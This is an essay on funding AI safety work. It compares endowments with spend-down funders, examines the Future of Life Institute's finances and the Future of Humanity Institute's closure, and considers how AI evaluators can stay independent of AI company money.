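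The Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center opened in 1991. Its scientists, along with many other laboratories and drug companies, helped develop the drug combinations that made HIV treatable. The center had five years to find other supporters before the foundation that created it closed. Rockefeller University, which became its partner in 1996, put the center's yearly research budget at $6.7 million and listed two NIH institutes and two AIDS charities among its funders.

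Ten years after the foundation closed, the centre was still attracting large grants. The Gates Foundation's *The Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center* (2006) records an award of $23.0 million over six years, or $3.8 million a year, for work on an HIV vaccine. The Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center's *Our Legacy* says the centre joined Columbia University in 2020. Rockefeller University's *Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center will end 23-year affiliation with Rockefeller* says the move would give it a permanent home after many years in a city-owned building. The centre outlived the foundation without an endowment large enough to pay for it, but it had to keep winning grants and eventually needed a university to take it in.

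### Olin and law and economics

John M. Olin made his fortune in chemicals and ammunition. He wanted his foundation to close within about a generation because he feared that later trustees would not share his belief in free markets. It closed in November 2005.

One of the fields the Olin Foundation supported was law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to study legal rules. For example, it might ask whether factories would prevent more accidents if they had to pay for them. The foundation funded programmes at Harvard, Yale, Chicago and other leading law schools, and Harvard's centre still carried Olin's name ten years after the foundation closed.

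Law schools could easily take over the main cost because they already had to employ professors. Someone who studies the economics of accidents can also teach the ordinary course on accident law, and tuition helps pay their salary. Once a law school gives such a scholar a permanent post, the field no longer needs a donor to keep them in it. Conferences and fellowships are easier for a school to cut than permanent posts.

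### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons policy, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. It made final grants to help grantees adjust, but kept its endowment and continued to fund other causes. AI is one of its newer interests. Devex's *As aid evaporates, are philanthropies in a charitable mood?* reports that MacArthur co-chairs Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year programme to give communities outside Silicon Valley a say in the technology's future.

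A field can receive less money from a funder that withdraws, as MacArthur did, than from one that plans to close. Suppose a funder has $100 million that earns 5% a year after inflation. If it plans to close in 15 years, it can give about $9.6 million a year, or $145 million in total. If it plans to last forever, it can give $5 million a year. If it then decides to leave with two years' notice, the field gets only $10 million more.

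The closing funder also leaves a larger funding gap, because its grantees are used to almost twice as much money a year. It therefore has to use the extra years to find successors, as Whitaker did, and should probably reduce its grants gradually. Otherwise a planned closure could do more damage than an ordinary withdrawal.

When a fund closes on a date it chose 15 years earlier, nobody has much reason to think worse of its grantees. But if a funder leaves the field and keeps its money, other donors may conclude that it no longer believed in the work. Such a funder could return, though, because it still has its endowment.

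Nuclear policy also had no obvious funder to replace the one that left. Governments spend heavily on nuclear weapons and on controlling them, but they have little reason to pay outside experts to criticise their policies. Many of those experts work at think tanks, which have no income from student fees. Other foundations could replace the lost grants only by finding new money or taking it from their other programmes.

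The Gates Foundation, which decided in May 2025 to close by 2045, is the largest foundation now winding down. A fund that earns a 5% real return and makes 20 equal annual payments can spend about 8% of its starting capital each year. The foundation has more time than Whitaker had, but its handover may be harder because many of the people it helps live in countries whose governments have little money. Other foundations may not be able to replace the Gates money, since experts quoted by Devex say they could not cover the cuts in American foreign aid.

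### Who would pay for AI safety

The fields of biomedical engineering and law and economics continued after their funders closed because universities and governments had their own reasons to keep funding them. Some AI safety work also has a funder with its own reasons to keep paying for it.

Technical research fits well into universities because a professor who studies how to test or control AI systems can also teach machine learning, which many students want to learn. A donor could therefore hand over a research centre to a university gradually. Suppose the centre costs $10 million a year. The donor pays everything in the first year and 20 percentage points less each year after that, until the university pays for everything from the sixth year on. The donor spends $30 million in total, compared with the $222 million needed to endow the centre permanently. Few universities would agree to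 this unless the centre also attracted students and research grants, but the donor would find out whether a university would agree before paying anything.

AI companies are another lasting source of money. They already pay for safety research that makes their products more reliable, and they hire many of the people donors have helped train. They have much less reason to pay for research that might support strict limits on what they build.

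Governments could pay more than either. A single NIH institute soon spent several times as much as Whitaker, and the United States and Britain both have government institutes that test AI systems. But in 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names, which suggests that official priorities can change quickly. NIH had also supported medical research for decades before it took up bioengineering, and no government agency has funded AI safety for nearly as long.

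Policy work and public advocacy have the weakest prospects. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes a field that a small group of private donors helped to start and that experts still lead. It compares the field to the nuclear safety community and contrasts it with climate change and animal welfare, which became mass movements. A group with a million members can survive the loss of a large donor by asking each member for a little more, but most AI safety groups have no members.

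Campos and Schiff also point out that some of the dangers may appear only in the future, so the field gets little feedback on which of its strategies work. This makes a handover harder. Whitaker's young researchers could take promising results to NIH, but a policy group often cannot show that it made a disaster less likely. Technical researchers have an easier task because they can test their methods on today's systems.

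AI safety has more donors than it used to. The funders in Manifund's table other than Coefficient Giving supplied $157 million in 2025 and expect to give about $850 million in 2026. But much of that money depends on AI share prices, so several of these funders could cut their grants at the same time.

Handing over a field also takes time. Whitaker needed 15 years, and Diamond's research centre had five. A funder who expects AGI within about four years has little reason to put much effort into finding funders for the 2040s, and would do better to use the higher payout rates discussed earlier.

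A fund that expects to have more time can endow its grantees when it closes. The Center for Strategic Philanthropy and Civil Society's *Mary Flagler Cary Charitable Trust (1968–2009)* describes a trust that protected its capital for more than 40 years, made yearly grants mainly from income, and gave its assets to long-term grantees as endowments when it closed. An AI safety fund could do the same for groups that no university, company or government is likely to support. At a 4.5% payout, a policy group that spends $2 million a year would need an endowment of about $44 million, so a fund with $100 million left could endow two such groups.

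## Whether an endowment makes an organisation independent

A policy group with a $44 million endowment does not have to ask donors for money each year, but others can still interfere with its work. AI companies can refuse to let it test their systems, and a host university can close it. A market crash can shrink its budget, and the donor may come to regret the gift. An endowment protects against some of these threats much better than against others.

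### The Future of Life Institute and Vitalik Buterin

The Future of Life Institute is a US nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI and gives grants to researchers. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu. The institute recorded $670.5 million in gifts that year, over 1,400 times what it had spent the year before. On its *Finances* page, the institute calls Buterin's gift "unconditional" and says that part of it "serves as an endowment".

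The table uses tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* and, for 2025, the audited Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*.

| Year | Gifts received | Spending, including grants | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5M | $0.5M | $2.4M |
| 2021 | $670.5M | $16.1M | $537.1M |
| 2022 | $0.02M | $379.0M | $11.6M |
| 2023 | $4.9M | $16.3M | $1.2M |
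| 2024 | $21.1M | $17.4M | $5.1M |
| 2025 | $45.2M | $46.2M | $4.3M |

The institute's own accounts therefore contain no endowment. In 2022 it gave away $372.7 million, much of it to new organisations it had set up. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a website for grant seekers, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation, which together make up half of the total.

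Despite the similar name, the Lightcone Foundation has no connection to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Siviq, a website that publishes nonprofits' tax returns, lists different directors for the two. Oliver Habryka was the only voting board member of Lightcone Infrastructure in 2024 and is not listed as a director of the foundation.

### Independence from new donors

The Future of Life Institute is one of the few AI safety groups that do not have to please an outside funder. It did no fundraising in 2025, and 99% of its income came from the Lightcone Foundation. Its accounts alone make it look extremely dependent, because nearly all its income came from one donor and its net assets at the end of the year would have covered about five weeks of spending, or about 11 weeks if it had stopped making grants to other groups.

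The institute has to stay on good terms with Lightcone's board. In 2022 that board's four members were Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. All four also sat on the institute's five-member board, so a quarrel between the two was unlikely. Formally, however, Lightcone is a supporting organisation for the Future of Life Foundation, not for the institute. If different people ever ran the two boards, the institute could lose nearly all its income and would probably have no legal claim to the money.

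How long the arrangement can last depends on Lightcone's payout rate, which has risen quickly. In 2022 Lightcone paid out $10 million, or about 6% of what it had received. All of it went into a donor-advised fund, so it may not have reached a working charity until later. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists about $46 million of later grants, apparently from 2023 and 2024. That is about 14% of Lightcone's assets a year. The profile also lists $174.4 million, probably Lightcone's assets at the end of 2024. If so, the $45.2 million Lightcone gave the institute in 2025 was a payout of at least 26%.

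At that rate, and with a real return of 5%, Lightcone would not have enough left for a full payment in 2029, which would make it a spend-down fund in practice. This is consistent with its 2022 tax return, where Lightcone reported no donor-restricted or board-designated endowment. The institute may have other money to draw on, because the other half of what it gave away in 2022 went elsewhere.

Spending this fast is reasonable for an organisation that expects AGI soon. With a four-year median forecast, the formula used earlier gave a best payout rate of 18%. But the institute also says the gift provides "long-term stability". At a 26% payout, that stability can't last much longer than four years unless the institute has other funds or finds new donors.

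### Independence from financial markets

An endowment makes an organisation more exposed to markets. An endowed institute bears the risk of a crash itself, whereas a donor who promises it $20 million a year bears that risk instead, at least for as long as they keep the promise.

The Future of Life Institute lost $123.6 million on the assets it sold in 2021, or 18% of the gifts it had recorded. Tokens like Shiba Inu can fall sharply in a few days, and a large seller pushes the price down further. The institute's *Statements of Financial Position* show another $150.8 million of investment losses in 2022. That was 28% of what it had at the start of the year, during which American shares lost about 18%.

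The two losses reduced the recorded value of the gifts by 41%. At a 4.5% payout, $670.5 million would support spending of about $30 million a year. The $396 million left after the losses would support about $18 million, before subtracting anything the institute had already spent. If the institute had hired staff based on the original figure, it would have had to dismiss many of them within two years. Instead, it spent $16–17 million a year from 2021 to 2024, apart from the large transfers of 2022, and expanded only in 2025.

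### Independence from the founder's later wishes

The endowment made the institute financially independent of Buterin. He has since publicly distanced himself from the institute, but he gave the money without conditions and cannot take it back. If he had promised the same sum in ten yearly instalments, he could have stopped paying as soon as he disagreed.

The Future of Life Institute says Buterin has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. Tallinn has given it much less, but he is one of its five directors and votes on those decisions. Another version of the institute's funding page named him as the only exception to its rule that donors do not influence its positions. The current version says he takes part under the same conflict-of-interest policy as every other director. A board seat therefore gives a donor more lasting influence than the size of the gift does.

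The new organisations add another step between Buterin's donation and the work it funds. He gave to the institute, the institute gave to Lightcone, and Lightcone gives money back to the institute each year. The institute's entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), describes the 2025 payment as an unrestricted donation, so the institute can use it for things Buterin might not have chosen. In 2025 the institute spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than on its own staff.

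A donor who wants to prevent such a shift has to set conditions before giving. They could restrict the gift to technical research, for example, or require the fund to go to a named charity if the institute changes direction. Each restriction makes the institute less independent and may stop it from responding to events. In a field that changes as quickly as AI, most donors would do better to choose people they trust and accept that they will sometimes disagree.

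### Independence from a host university

Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute shows how little protection money gives an organisation against a hostile host university. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it was one of the first academic centres to study the risks of advanced AI. Funding was not its main problem. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended giving it up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on hiring enough people.

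In the institute's account of the dispute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, conceded in a final report on its history that it had made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of the university.

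The Future of Humanity Institute was funded by grants, so its closure does not directly show what an endowment would have done. But an endowment held within Oxford would probably not have saved it, because the university would have owned the fund and employed the staff. A donor could have restricted the money to the institute's field, but that would not have forced the faculty to renew anyone's contract, and Oxford might have kept the endowment and appointed different people to spend it.

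One of the institute's teams, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already left in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, and it kept operating after the institute closed. It needed donors willing to pay for the move, and it gave up the prestige of being part of Oxford, which can help an organisation recruit staff and get governments' attention.

A donor can get some of the benefits of both by giving the endowment to an outside body that pays the university under renewable agreements. Suppose the agreement requires two years' notice from either side. If the university ended it, the outside body would have two years to find another host and would still own the whole endowment. The Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center changed universities without closing, though it had to win its own grants. In the United States, the outside body would also avoid the tax on rich universities, but it might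 have to meet the 5% payout rule.

### The cost of weaker oversight

An organisation whose endowment lets it ignore bad donors can ignore good ones too. Economists have looked for evidence that this makes rich charities careless.

*Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms* (2006), by John Core, Wayne Guay and Rodrigo Verdi, examined American charities whose endowments were larger than their circumstances seemed to justify. It considered three explanations: the charities might be saving for growth, they might have unusually good supervision that made it safe to hold more money, or their managers might be accumulating wealth because nobody stopped them.

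The evidence fitted the third explanation best. Most of the excess endowments persisted for years, and the charities with them did not expand their programmes or investments faster than others. They spent less on their charitable work and paid their chief executives, other officers and directors more. These are correlations, and the higher pay may partly reflect the cost of hiring people with the skills to manage a large fund, but that would not explain why the charities spent less on their programmes.

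In *Precautionary Savings and the Governance of Nonprofit Organizations* (2005), Raymond Fisman and Glenn Hubbard compared charities in American states that supervise them closely with charities in states that supervise them weakly. Where supervision was weak, managers' pay tracked donations more closely, and charities put a smaller share of those donations into their endowments.

The two results are more compatible than they first seem. If endowments themselves caused the trouble, one would expect poorly supervised charities to build larger ones, but Fisman and Hubbard found that they saved less. It seems more likely that poorly supervised managers misuse whatever money they have, overspending new donations in some charities and hoarding old ones in others. An endowed organisation therefore needs someone to provide the supervision that donors otherwise would.

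The Future of Life Institute has few such people. In its 2022 tax return, Lightcone counted only one of its four directors as independent and disclosed that its president and treasurer were related. Lightcone reported no conflicts of interest that year. The institute paid its officers nothing in 2020. In 2025 it paid one board member $470,826 in salary and employment costs and another $333,185 in consulting fees. These payments do not show that anything is wrong, since an organisation that spends $46 million a year needs paid leaders and AI companies pay senior people far more. But unlike most nonprofits, the institute has no large outside funder who could question them.

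It has not hoarded money the way Core and colleagues describe. Its spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025, and more than half of the 2025 total went to other charities.

Defenders of endowments can reply that donors make mistakes too. The FTX Future Fund's grantees, for example, were accountable to a donor who turned out to be a fraud. Donors also know less about the work than the people doing it, and many prefer projects that produce visible results within a year. Fisman and Hubbard's approach provides little evidence on whether donors would have chosen better than the managers who disappoint them.

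This reply is strongest for AI safety, where many large donors own shares in the companies that the field tries to influence. Supervision by such donors may make a group more careful with money but also less willing to criticise those companies. Independent directors are a better substitute for that supervision. Most members of the board that holds the endowment should have no paid role in the institute. The board could also pay outsiders to review the work every few years and publish their findings. The Markey Trust did this near its end, but regular reviews would come early enough for the institute to act on the criticism.

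### Evaluators and money from AI companies

Independence matters most for *evaluators*, organisations that test AI systems and publish what they find. An evaluator that depends on a company for income has a reason to soften bad results, and people may distrust its good results even if it has not softened any.

OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, and nobody has shown that it did. But Epoch later apologised for not telling some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding.

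METR does not let AI companies pay for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. An endowment could pay for the computing but not for access to a model before its release, which only the company or a government can grant. A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can refuse it access next time. A law that guarantees access may therefore matter more to evaluators than an endowment of any size.

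The Future of Life Institute goes further than METR and refuses all donations from governments and AI companies, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Musk funded its first research grants soon after its founding in 2014, before he owned an AI company. The institute had long since spent that money, so it could later reject his company's donations without losing income it relied on. A group that still received a tenth of its budget from him each year would have found the decision much harder.

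The policy doesn't remove every link to the companies. Tallinn, one of the institute's five directors, was an early investor in Anthropic, so he may gain or lose from policies the institute campaigns for.

### Whether funds that hold AI shares are acceptable

Few groups can copy this policy in full. The three funders that supply about 70% of the money expected for AI safety in 2026 all depend at least partly on AI shares. An evaluator that refused every link to the industry would have to compete for the remaining 30% or so.

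However, the links differ in strength. The table ranks five possible funding sources for an evaluator that tests a company's models, from most to least compromising.

| Source of money | Can the company stop it? | Does the source lose money if the company's shares fall? |
|---|---|---|
| A fee from the company | Yes | Yes |
| A fund that the company owns, such as Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | Yes |
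| Yearly grants from a donor who works at the company | Not directly | Yes |
| Yearly grants from an outside donor who owns its shares | No | Yes |
| One unconditional gift of shares, which the evaluator sells at once | No | Not on the shares it gave |

The OpenAI Foundation does not fit neatly into the table, because it controls the company rather than being controlled by it. An evaluator of OpenAI's models should probably treat the foundation as the company. Most of the foundation's assets would also lose value if a damaging report lowered OpenAI's share price.

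A company also benefits when a respected evaluator accepts its money. Reuters' *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026) places Anthropic's promise of 5% of its shares in the context of a growing debate about who should benefit from AI's wealth. A company in that position has good reason to fund well-known critics. Opponents could then describe those critics as part of the company's lobbying effort, even if nobody had asked them to change anything they wrote.

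The influence can begin before any money arrives. Pollard reports that nonprofits are preparing to expand in the hope of receiving Anthropic wealth. Some of them may already avoid publishing things that would annoy Anthropic employees, and grantmakers may avoid recommending groups that call for a pause. This pressure is hard to detect because it leaves articles unwritten and applications unsubmitted. An evaluator with enough capital for five or ten years has less reason to give in to it.

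The safest way to use AI wealth is therefore to accept it once, as an endowment. Suppose an Anthropic employee gives an evaluator enough shares, without conditions, to endow its whole budget of $10 million a year. The evaluator sells them and buys a diversified portfolio. The donor may hope for favourable treatment but has no further payment to withhold. The evaluator should tell the public where the money came from and promise not to accept another gift from anyone who still works at a company it tests. Without that promise, it would have a reason to keep the donor happy.

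Evaluators that cannot get such a gift can still limit how much they depend on AI shareholders. One with a $10 million budget could take no more than $2 million a year from people with large holdings in any one company, and publish the share of its income that comes from AI shareholders. If one company's shareholders stopped giving after a critical report, the evaluator would lose at most a fifth of its budget, and a reserve could cover the loss while it looked for other donors.

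The evaluator's own investments raise the same problem. The earlier calculation suggested that an institute with a $222 million endowment should keep about $31 million of it in AI shares as a hedge against rising salaries. If all of that were in one company and a critical report reduced the share price by 10%, the evaluator would lose $3.1 million, almost a third of its yearly budget. If the whole endowment were instead in a broad index fund and the company made up 3% of the fund, the direct loss would be less than $0.7 million. An evaluator should therefore give up most of the hedge and hold AI companies only through broad index funds, while a grantmaker that doesn't test models can keep more of the hedge.
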